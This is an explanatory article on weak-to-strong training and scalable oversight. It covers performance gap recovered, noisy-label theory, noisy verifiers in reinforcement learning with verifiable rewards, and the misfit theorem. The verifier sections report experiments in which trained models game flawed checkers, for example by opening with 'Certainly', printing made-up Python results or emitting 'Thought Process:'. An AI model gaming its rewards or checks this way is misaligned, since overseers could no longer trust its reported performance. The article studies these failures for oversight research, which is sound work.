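# Do weak labels carry enough information about the target? The central assumption of weak-to-strong training

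## What does weak-to-strong training assume about its labels?

Weak-to-strong training trains an AI model on judgements from a source less capable than the model itself. The source, called the weak supervisor, can be a smaller model or a person. The model being trained is called the strong student. The supervisor labels each example in a set, with labels such as "this answer is correct" or "this program is unsafe". Some of these weak labels are wrong, but the student trains on all of them. The hope is that the student becomes a better judge than the supervisor, a result known as weak-to-strong generalization.

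Interest in the method comes from a problem in supervising advanced AI. A standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether such code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same example and adds that the problem may not stay theoretical for much longer, since models already write vast amounts of code.

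Researchers want to study how people can supervise AI systems they cannot fully check before the problem becomes pressing. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an analogy in which a small model represents the human supervisors and a large model represents the system they supervise. The experimenters choose tasks with known answers so that they can measure how well the large model does, which people supervising a real system of this kind could not do.

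### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment consists of three rounds of fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already pretrained model on a particular task.

1. The experimenters fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and recorded its predictions on the second. Those predictions, stored as probabilities, are the weak labels.
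2. They fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

All three models then take the same test, marked against the correct answers. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

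A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of the team's smaller experiments, on recognising objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a simple classifier on top of a newer network that had learned from images without labels. It scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones. The student therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 percentage points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.58.

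A larger student network reached 64.2% and its ceiling rose to 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. This student is more accurate than the smaller one but has a lower PGR, because the ratio measures how much of a particular student's potential the weak labels brought out. PGR is therefore a poor guide to how good the resulting model is. It also becomes meaningless when there is hardly any gap to recover. The open-source research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment on openly available models, set aside four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

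### Eliciting versus teaching

Training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it is not obvious why the student should ever outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues proposed that the student already has most of what it needs. Intuitively, a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to judge whether the code follows the user's instructions. On this view, the supervisor only has to elicit abilities the student already has, by indicating which ones the task requires.

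*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between latent and absent capabilities more exact. If a capability is latent, the correct rule is already among a small set of candidates, and the examples only have to single it out. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can produce all three, and one example is enough to show which is wanted. If the capability is absent, the model has to learn the rule from the examples, which takes far more data.

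A correct yes/no label can, on average, rule out at most half of a set of equally likely candidate rules, so singling out one rule from 1,024 takes about ten well-chosen labels. Wrong labels raise the number, but it can stay small. In practice, however, latent and absent capabilities can look identical because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, both can produce the same poor performance before fine-tuning and the same improvement after it.

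*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a geometric version of the idea. It treats each input as a point with d coordinates and supposes that the right score depends on a single direction in that space. Pretraining has already narrowed the student's search to a much smaller subspace with s dimensions, and the weak labels pick out the direction within it. The number of examples required grows roughly as s to the power 3/2, however large d is, which explains why eliciting can take few examples. But the theorem assumes a supervisor that already points almost exactly in the right direction, and it does not guarantee that the student will get any closer than the supervisor did. It also leaves open when the labels are good enough to elicit the right thing.

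The claim that the supervisor teaches nothing is probably too strong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fine-tuned students on weak labels across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, then grouped the test questions by which models had answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students answered correctly 71.9% of the time, which only elicitation can explain. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students still scored 42.2%, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some of the 42.2% may be noise, since two copies of a model trained on different labels will disagree about borderline questions, and random guessing would get half of these two-way questions right. The 71.9% figure is firmer, and it supports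 the view that elicitation is a large part of how weak-to-strong training works.

### The premise and its two parts

Both accounts rest on an assumption about the labels. Call whatever the trainer wants the student to judge the target criterion. Burns and colleagues had in mind criteria such as whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, or whether a piece of code contains a security hole. The informativeness premise is that the weak labels, together with what the student already knows, are enough to pick out the target criterion. It has two parts:

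- The student must represent the target criterion. Somewhere in what it learned during pretraining there must be a distinction that matches the one the trainer cares about, or the materials for building it.
- The labels must favour that criterion over every rival the student could learn instead. A rival is any other rule that agrees with the labels reasonably well, for example "the code looks tidy" in place of "the code is safe".

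In the founding paper, Burns and colleagues listed the first part as an assumption. They wrote that their plan needs concepts such as honesty to be natural enough to a future model for weak supervision to elicit them, and they did not claim that this holds by default. Their test tasks may have made the assumption look more plausible than it is. Simple science questions very probably occur in some form in the pretraining data, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text. The photograph experiment partly tested this concern, because its student had never seen a classification label before AlexNet's.

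Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They ran weak-to-strong training on hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, from two open model families called Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, while students from later checkpoints succeeded. The change was abrupt enough that the researchers called it a phase transition. In their mathematical model, a student that starts from random weights cannot learn a hard target from the available data even if every label is correct, so pretraining has to bring it close to the target first. The analysis also requires the supervisor's judgements to have a definite positive correlation with the truth, so each part of the premise matches one of its conditions.

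The first part requires the student to be able to represent the criterion. Starting with an advantage over the supervisor is one way for the training to succeed, but it is not necessary. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a theoretical case in which the student outperforms the supervisor even though both have the same capacity and follow the same training rule. The result depends on the number of weakly labelled examples, which must be large enough for the student to learn the target but small enough that it does not also learn the supervisor's error.

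EleutherAI's researchers suggest a useful way to think about the second part. They compare the student to a Bayesian reasoner, who weighs how plausible a rule was beforehand against how well it fits the data. In symbols, each rule r that the student might learn gets a score:

score(r) = log (prior plausibility of r) + log (probability of the labels if r is true)

The student learns the target criterion only if that criterion scores higher than every rival. One rival, the rule "answer as the supervisor would", fits the labels better whenever the supervisor has made mistakes. The target criterion must then have a large enough first term, its prior, to offset the worse fit, which means it must be the more natural rule for this student. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian inference, and nobody can read these priors off a real model, but the comparison shows that how informative labels are depends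 on the student.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

The share of labels that are correct has no bearing on the first part of the premise, which concerns the student. An early checkpoint and a late one can be trained on identical labels, and one can end up performing better than the supervisor while the other performs worse.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the second part too. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 800 right. If the 200 mistakes fall at random, the true rule, "unsafe if it has a security hole", agrees with 800 labels, and no other simple rule is likely to do better. Now suppose instead that the supervisor marks every program that uses an unfamiliar library as unsafe, and that all 200 mistakes are safe programs marked unsafe for this reason. The rule "unsafe if it has a security hole or uses that library" then agrees with all 1,000 labels.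 Accuracy is 80% in both cases, but in the second the wrong rule fits the labels better than the true one. Burns and colleagues saw this in practice when they made several sets of labels with equal error rates but different patterns of error, and the students' results varied widely.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove the point for a simplified student, one that learns the closest match to its labels among the functions it can represent. Performance here means average squared error, so lower is better. Any function splits into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot, and the errors come out as follows:

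supervisor's error = (representable part of the supervisor's mistakes) + (unrepresentable part of the mistakes)

student's error = (unrepresentable part of the target) + (representable part of the supervisor's mistakes)

The two terms in the second line correspond closely to the two parts of the premise. The first is large when the student cannot express the target criterion, and the second is large when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn. The supervisor's error does not measure the first term, and it mixes the second with mistakes the student would have filtered out anyway. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Equally accurate supervision can therefore produce a student that is clearly better than its supervisors or one that is worse. The result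 is exact only for simple linear students of this kind, but it rules out any general rule for calculating the labels' value from their accuracy alone.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but the margin varied widely across the three settings.

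On 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 supervised it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was closer to a quarter, but changing the training objective raised it to almost 80%. Larger students recovered more of the gap. EleutherAI later trained a student with eight billion parameters on labels from a supervisor with half a billion, and the student recovered some of the gap on all 21 language tasks that had one.

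On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, whereas on language tasks it rose. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Those students evidently already had relevant knowledge, and training on the labels drew them away from it. This suggests that the second part of the premise is the one that failed.

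The weakest results came from reward modelling, where the model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This setting is the closest to the intended use, since RLHF trains chatbots against such reward models.

Recovery on preference data is not always low. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a public dataset of chat preferences and two small open models. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

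In a case like reward modelling, a low PGR cannot by itself show whether the weak labels were at fault or the student lacked the knowledge they were supposed to elicit. Dividing by the gap to the ceiling is meant to account for the student's capability, but the ceiling model was trained on correct labels, which may have taught it a criterion that the student never had in usable form. Burns and colleagues listed the contrast between language tasks and reward models among their open questions. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), theoretical work has since concentrated on when a strong student outperforms its weak supervisor.

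## When can a student learn the right answer from wrong labels?

Statisticians were studying wrong labels long before anyone trained language models on them. They usually suppose that each example has a true label, which some process then flips with a certain probability. Whether a student can see past the flips depends mostly on what determines that probability:

- In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Angluin and Laird analysed this case in 1988.
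- In class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true answer. A reviewer might miss 30% of unsafe programs but wrongly flag only 5% of safe ones. Natarajan and colleagues worked out how to learn from such labels in 2013.
- In instance-dependent noise, the chance depends on the example itself. The reviewer might make more mistakes on long programs.

Symmetric noise consists entirely of random errors, which nothing about the example predicts. Instance-dependent noise can include systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a student could learn from the examples. Burns and colleagues pointed out that weak models' errors are instance-dependent, which makes them much harder to handle than symmetric noise.

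### The noise formula

Take a yes/no criterion such as "this program is unsafe", and call the unsafe programs positive. Let r1 be the chance that the supervisor labels a truly positive example negative, and r0 the chance that it labels a truly negative example positive. A positive label can arise in two ways: the example is positive and the supervisor is right, or the example is negative and the supervisor is wrong. Adding the two gives

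P(label positive | x) = (1 − r1) × P(truly positive | x) + r0 × P(truly negative | x)

where x stands for everything the student can see about the example. The two probabilities on the right add up to 1, so this simplifies to

P(label positive | x) = (1 − r0 − r1) × P(truly positive | x) + r0

With enough weak labels, a student can estimate the left-hand side. The trainer wants P(truly positive | x), and the formula shows when it can be recovered from the left-hand side.

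If r0 + r1 = 1, the first term vanishes and the labels carry no information, however many there are. This happens, for example, when a supervisor marks 70% of unsafe programs as unsafe but also marks 70% of safe ones as unsafe. If the sum is greater than 1, the labels are negatively correlated with the correct ones, and a student that takes them at face value learns the opposite of the criterion.

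When the noise is symmetric, both rates equal r and the formula becomes (1 − 2r) × P(truly positive | x) + r. If r is below one half, this is greater than one half exactly when P(truly positive | x) is. A student that always picks the more probable label therefore makes the same decisions as it would with correct labels, even if 40% of the labels are wrong.

Unequal error rates shift the threshold. Suppose the supervisor never flags a safe program but misses 40% of the unsafe ones, so r0 = 0 and r1 = 0.4. The supervisor is then more likely to label a program "unsafe" than "safe" only if the program has at least an 83% chance of being unsafe (0.5 / 0.6). A student that predicts the more probable label would pass a program with an 80% chance of being unsafe. If the supervisor missed 60%, the student would never flag anything, although the labels would still be informative.

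The labels still rank the programs correctly, because a program that is more likely to be unsafe is also more likely to get an "unsafe" label. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to a sorting problem in gamma-ray astronomy, notes that a student can learn the best scoring rule directly from labels with class-dependent noise. The only difficulty is setting the cutoff, which depends on r0 and r1, and the trainer may not know these values.

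Noise also raises the number of labels required. With correct labels, every positive example has a positive label and no negative example does, a gap of 100 percentage points. Flipping a share r of the labels multiplies that gap by 1 − 2r. The random fluctuation in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so a student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels to detect the narrower gap as reliably. It needs 6.25 times as many at r = 0.3, 25 times at r = 0.4 and 2,500 times at r = 0.49. When the supervisor is a small model that labels examples almost for free, even the larger multiples may be practical.

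### When the noise varies between examples

The result for symmetric noise still holds when the error rate varies between examples, as long as it stays below one half for every example. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* for the case where the chance of an error, r(x), depends on the example x but not on its true label. The more probable label is then still the right one for every x.

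They also bounded the error of a student that has not learned perfectly. If its error rate on the noisy labels is within some margin of the best possible, its error rate on the true labels is within 1/(1 − 2r) times that margin of the best possible, where r is now the highest noise rate for any input. With noise of up to 30%, a student within 2 percentage points of the best error rate on the noisy labels is within 5 points of the best on the true labels.

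The theorem assumes a student flexible enough to represent whatever rule fits best. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who showed that common training methods can produce a linear classifier no more accurate than random guessing, even under symmetric noise.

The guarantee also covers only plain accuracy. If missing a flaw would do serious harm, a trainer might want to flag every program with at least a 5% chance of being unsafe. By the noise formula, the matching cutoff on the weak labels is 0.05 + 0.9 × r(x), which is 14% for programs where the reviewer errs one time in ten and 41% where the reviewer errs four times in ten. No single cutoff works for both, so the student would have to know how often the reviewer errs on each kind of program.

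Human labelling errors may do fairly little harm if they cluster on hard cases. Menon and colleagues consider noise that is highest for borderline examples, which they think is a reasonable model of human labelling. Under some further conditions, labels with this noise still rank the examples correctly.

None of these results help on inputs where the supervisor is wrong more often than right. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of the programs that contain a particular flaw. Whether the student sees 10 of these programs or 10,000, about 90% are labeled "safe", so more data only makes it more certain of the wrong answer. The labels would look the same if the flaw were harmless and the reviewer were right 90% of the time.

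This requires a student that can distinguish examples inside the region from the rest. Whether an error counts as random also depends on the student. A supervisor model usually gives the same label to the same example every time, so its chance of error on any one example is either 0 or 1. Its errors look random only to a student that cannot find the pattern behind them. A more capable student can find more patterns, so a large model may learn to reproduce errors that are noise to a small one.

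### Two supervisors who are both 80% accurate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 500 are safe, 300 contain familiar flaws and 200 contain a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor that opens only on a certain date. Supervisor A mislabels a random fifth of each group. Supervisor B labels every program with the hidden flaw as safe and labels the rest correctly.

| Programs | Number | "Unsafe" labels from A | "Unsafe" labels from B |
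|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Familiar flaw | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Hidden flaw | 200 | 160 | 0 |

Each supervisor gets 800 labels right. Suppose the student can tell the three groups apart and adopts the majority label in each. It will classify all 1,000 programs correctly if it learns from A, but will pass all 200 programs with the hidden flaw if it learns from B. With 100,000 programs instead of 1,000, B would mislabel 20,000 in the same way, and the student would still make the same mistake.

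The average error rates for safe and unsafe programs do not reveal the problem either. For A, r0 and r1 are both 0.2. For B, r0 is 0 and r1 is 0.4, because B misses 200 of the 500 unsafe programs. The factor 1 − r0 − r1 is 0.6 for both, so the labels look equally informative on average, even though B's r1 combines an error rate of 0 on familiar flaws with an error rate of 1 on the hidden flaw.

How much harm B does depends on the student's concepts. If the student had only a general concept of a security flaw and could not tell the hidden flaw from the others, it would treat the 500 flawed programs as one group, with 300 of them labeled "unsafe". Following the majority label, it would flag all 500 and make no mistakes. If it could not detect the hidden flaw at all, it would group the 200 programs with that flaw with the safe ones and pass them.

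A capable student probably has both the general concept and the specific one. It will then learn the true rule, "unsafe if it has any flaw", from B's labels only if that rule is so natural to the student that it outweighs 200 exceptions.

### Experiments with controlled errors

Burns and colleagues ran experiments in which they chose the errors. One set used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. A mid-sized model turned each question from SciQ, a science dataset, into a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a probe that received only the first k numbers, and the student was a probe that received all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

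With these labels, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than the supervisor was right, which suggests it had learned the mistakes too. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Trained on these labels, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels were.

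A third version added various amounts of random noise to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 numbers. The student's accuracy came close to that of the original supervisor, so training in effect removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Linear probes are much simpler than fine-tuned language models, so the team also tried different error patterns on its ordinary language tasks. They made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. The wrong labels fell on:

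1. the examples that the weak supervisor itself got wrong
2. random examples
3. the longest prompts
4. the shortest prompts
5. the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
6. the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

The type of label error affected how students learned during training as well as their PGR. With the supervisor's own mistakes, students often generalised well at first and then began to reproduce the mistakes. They did so much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is easy to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the researchers made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's label into the prompt, the average PGR was almost zero.

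These results agree well with the classical theory, but the favourable ones are of limited use. Burns and colleagues stress that researchers can easily choose errors that a student will overcome, such as random flips, but that these are very unlike the errors people would make when supervising a superhuman model.

### Labels that are barely better than chance

A student can learn the right answer from a very poor supervisor if the supervisor's errors are of the right kind. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a simplified setting in which the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% while the student's approaches 100%.

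In their model, each example is a long list of normally distributed numbers, called features, and the true label depends on only one of them. The student's pretraining has given extra emphasis to a small group of features that includes the important one. The supervisor uses a subset of the same features, with less emphasis on the important one. It trains on a few correctly labeled examples, then labels a much larger set for the student. The supervisor and student are both linear classifiers with the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly, including any mistakes.

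The student's accuracy then depends on a single ratio, λ. This is the amount of the true signal that survives both rounds of training, divided by the amount of contamination from irrelevant features:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ) / π

A ratio of 0 gives 50% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. Intuitively, the supervisor's rule leans very slightly towards the important feature, and its errors are spread thinly over many other features. Because the student gives the important feature more weight, the slight lean can add up over many examples until it outweighs the contamination. Wu and Sahai prove that the student guesses at random below a threshold number of weak labels, and that above it the student's error rate tends to zero as the problem grows. In simulations that started from 50 correct labels, the supervisor stayed close to chance while the student's accuracy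 rose with the number of weak labels.

As in the probe experiment, the student in this model could copy the supervisor exactly, but here it does not. So a student that can represent the supervisor's errors does not always learn them. The number of labels may explain part of the difference. The theorem sets both a lower and an upper limit on the number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating the supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features.

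The result also relies on conditions that real tasks may not meet. If the true label did not align as closely with one of the emphasised features, Wu and Sahai expect that the student would move from one intermediate level of accuracy to another. A student with the same features as its supervisor would gain nothing. The weak labels must also be at least barely better than chance, which corresponds to r0 + r1 being just under 1 in the noise formula.

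### Reinforcement learning with noisy verifiers

The factor 1 − r0 − r1 also appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker, the verifier, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The verifier acts as the weak supervisor and can be far less capable than the model. It accepts correct answers at the true-positive rate, TPR = 1 − r1, and wrong answers at the false-positive rate, FPR = r0. The factor is therefore TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

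Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested directly whether J has to be positive. In their mathematical model, the share p of wrong answers changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative.

They then trained a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. After training, it solved:

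| J | Wrong answers accepted (r0) | Correct answers rejected (r1) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct answers. A student that went by the more probable label would have concluded that every answer was wrong. RLVR avoids this error because it compares attempts at the same problem, so it needs only a ranking of the answers, not a cutoff between right and wrong.

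Rad and colleagues also argue that random noise with a positive J affects only the speed of learning, not the final result, but their runs were too short to settle this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two smaller Qwen models on school mathematics, the gap in accuracy persisted even with far more attempts per problem. That counts against the idea that extra computing power can make up for noise, though more attempts per problem is not the same as longer training. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, noise also lowers the final result if training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as it often does.

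Other experiments confirm that models can tolerate a lot of random noise, within limits. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems and, for some problems, reversed the verdict on every attempt. Performance fell by less than 1 percentage point with noise of up to 20%, and by about 2 points at 30%, although the uncertainty was larger than these differences. Performance dropped sharply once noise reached 40%.

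The effect of random errors also seems to depend on how they are grouped. At a noise rate of 10%, inverting all the verdicts on a problem together gave a best score of 0.891, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. Inverting each test result separately gave 0.854. When all the verdicts flip together, the update for that problem is exactly reversed, so with noise rate p the average update is still 1 − 2p times the clean one. Separate flips distort the comparison between attempts. Some of these conditions had only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

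Training can fail even when J is positive. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. It also reports that a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. J is 0.4 at that noise level, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts only slower learning.

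A higher score after training does not prove that the rewards were informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. The test questions may have been in its pretraining data, or the training algorithm may have amplified a useful habit the model already had, such as reasoning in code. In either case, the gain from random rewards came from what the student had already learned, not from the labels.

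### Systematic errors in rewards

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of real mistakes. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier makes the same mistake on every attempt. It rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that matches the wrong key, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive on average.

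Earlier research had suggested that models could learn almost as well from a dataset of wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in that dataset were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower than one trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

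Ordinary human errors had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 database queries that people had written as reference answers, 372 needed correcting. Training on the original versions gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is probably the closest of these experiments to weak-to-strong training with human supervisors, because nobody introduced the errors on purpose.

Systematic errors can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning. In fine-tuning the examples are fixed, so an error that affects 1% of them continues to affect 1%. In reinforcement learning the student produces the examples, and it can learn to produce more of the kind the verifier wrongly accepts.

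Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this with arithmetic problems. They started from a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time:

- Random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result.
- Rejecting correct answers with a certain format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid the format. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.
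- Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" made progress stall below the normal level. The model learned to begin with the word and mostly still reasoned correctly.
- Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model learned to write Python-like code, followed by a made-up result.

The last two cases differ in the quality of the answers that contain the word. Egashira and colleagues compared answers that contained a given phrase with the model's other answers to the same question. If answers with the phrase were common at the start and worse than average, rewarding the phrase caused a collapse. If they were better than average, progress only stalled. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to disappear before they did any harm.

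J does not predict these outcomes. The verifier that rewarded "python" still accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was always 100% and J could never be negative, yet performance collapsed. The starting error rate does not reliably predict the outcomes either. A verifier that accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the second had a lower starting error rate.

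Errors that nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report using a language model as the verifier, which tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But not every systematic error has this effect. In another study, faulty unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training rewards, but the student never learned to exploit the faulty tests and its real performance did not suffer.

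Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur, but their evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

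## Which of the supervisor's errors does the student inherit?

In the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, students dropped the random errors in their labels and kept the systematic ones. Since 2024, theorists have tried to predict more exactly which errors a student inherits. Their main answer is that it inherits the errors that it can represent and that its training leads it to fit, and filters out the rest.

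Much of this work concerns regression, where the labels are numbers. For example, a supervisor might score each program's security from 0 to 10. A model's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the correct ones.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a model as a fixed representation from pretraining with a simple function on top. Fine-tuning changes only the simple function. It searches the set of functions available to the student and picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem needs two conditions:

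- The set is convex, which means that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning trains only a last linear layer.
- The set contains the target.

It then follows that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's scores and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The theorem assumes nothing about the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

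In the proof, f is the target, g is the supervisor's function, s is the student's function, and avg is the average over examples.

1. The student s is the closest available function to g. Since the set is convex, moving s a small fraction t of the way towards f gives another available function, which cannot be closer to g than s is.
2. This move changes the squared distance to g by −2t × avg[(g − s)(f − s)] + t² × avg[(f − s)²]. The change cannot be negative. When t is tiny the first term dominates, so avg[(g − s)(f − s)] must be zero or less.
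3. The supervisor's error is avg[(g − f)²]. Writing g − f as (g − s) − (f − s) and expanding the square gives avg[(g − s)²] + avg[(f − s)²] − 2 × avg[(g − s)(f − s)].
4. The first of these terms is the misfit and the second is the student's error. By step 2, the third is zero or more. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

Geometrically, the three functions are points, and the average squared difference between two functions is the squared distance between their points. Training projects g onto the set, which means it moves from g to the nearest point in the set, s. The triangle formed by g, s and f has an angle of at least 90 degrees at s, so the side from g to f is the longest. If the set is flat, as it is for linear functions, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality, by Pythagoras' theorem.

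A student that can copy its supervisor exactly gains nothing under this theorem. If the set contains g, the nearest point to g is g itself, so the misfit is zero and the student has the same error as the supervisor. The student in the probe experiment was roughly in this position. Flexibility can therefore be a disadvantage, and the ideal student in this theory can express the target but not the supervisor's mistakes.

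Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on predicting molecular properties. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were two-layer models with very little pretraining. The student's gain closely matched the misfit. The theorem also suggests choosing, among students trained by different supervisors, the one with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the student chosen this way was the best of eight.

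However, the chosen student's error was 1.07, while the supervisor's error minus the misfit was only 0.90. Under the simple theorem, the student's error cannot exceed that difference, but real tasks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. A more general version adds terms for how far the target lies outside the student's set and for the limited number of examples. The rule also requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error.

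A large misfit between student and supervisor indicates a large improvement only if the student can come close to representing the target. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the supervisor had the better representation, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse. The same happened when they cut the pretraining data so much that the simpler model ended up with the better representation.

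### Equal supervisors, unequal students

If the target lies partly outside the student's set, the student has some error even with correct labels. Li and Cai's formula from the first section covers this case for students that project onto a flat set. It adds the part of the target that the student cannot represent to the part of the supervisor's mistakes that it can represent.

Their example, in which equally accurate supervisors leave students with errors of 3 and 6, needs only two directions. Suppose a student can represent flaws within a single file but not flaws that arise from the interaction of several files. The second kind contributes 2 to the student's error whatever the labels are. The supervisors make mistakes along both directions:

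| | Mistakes the student can represent | Mistakes it cannot represent | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Situation 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

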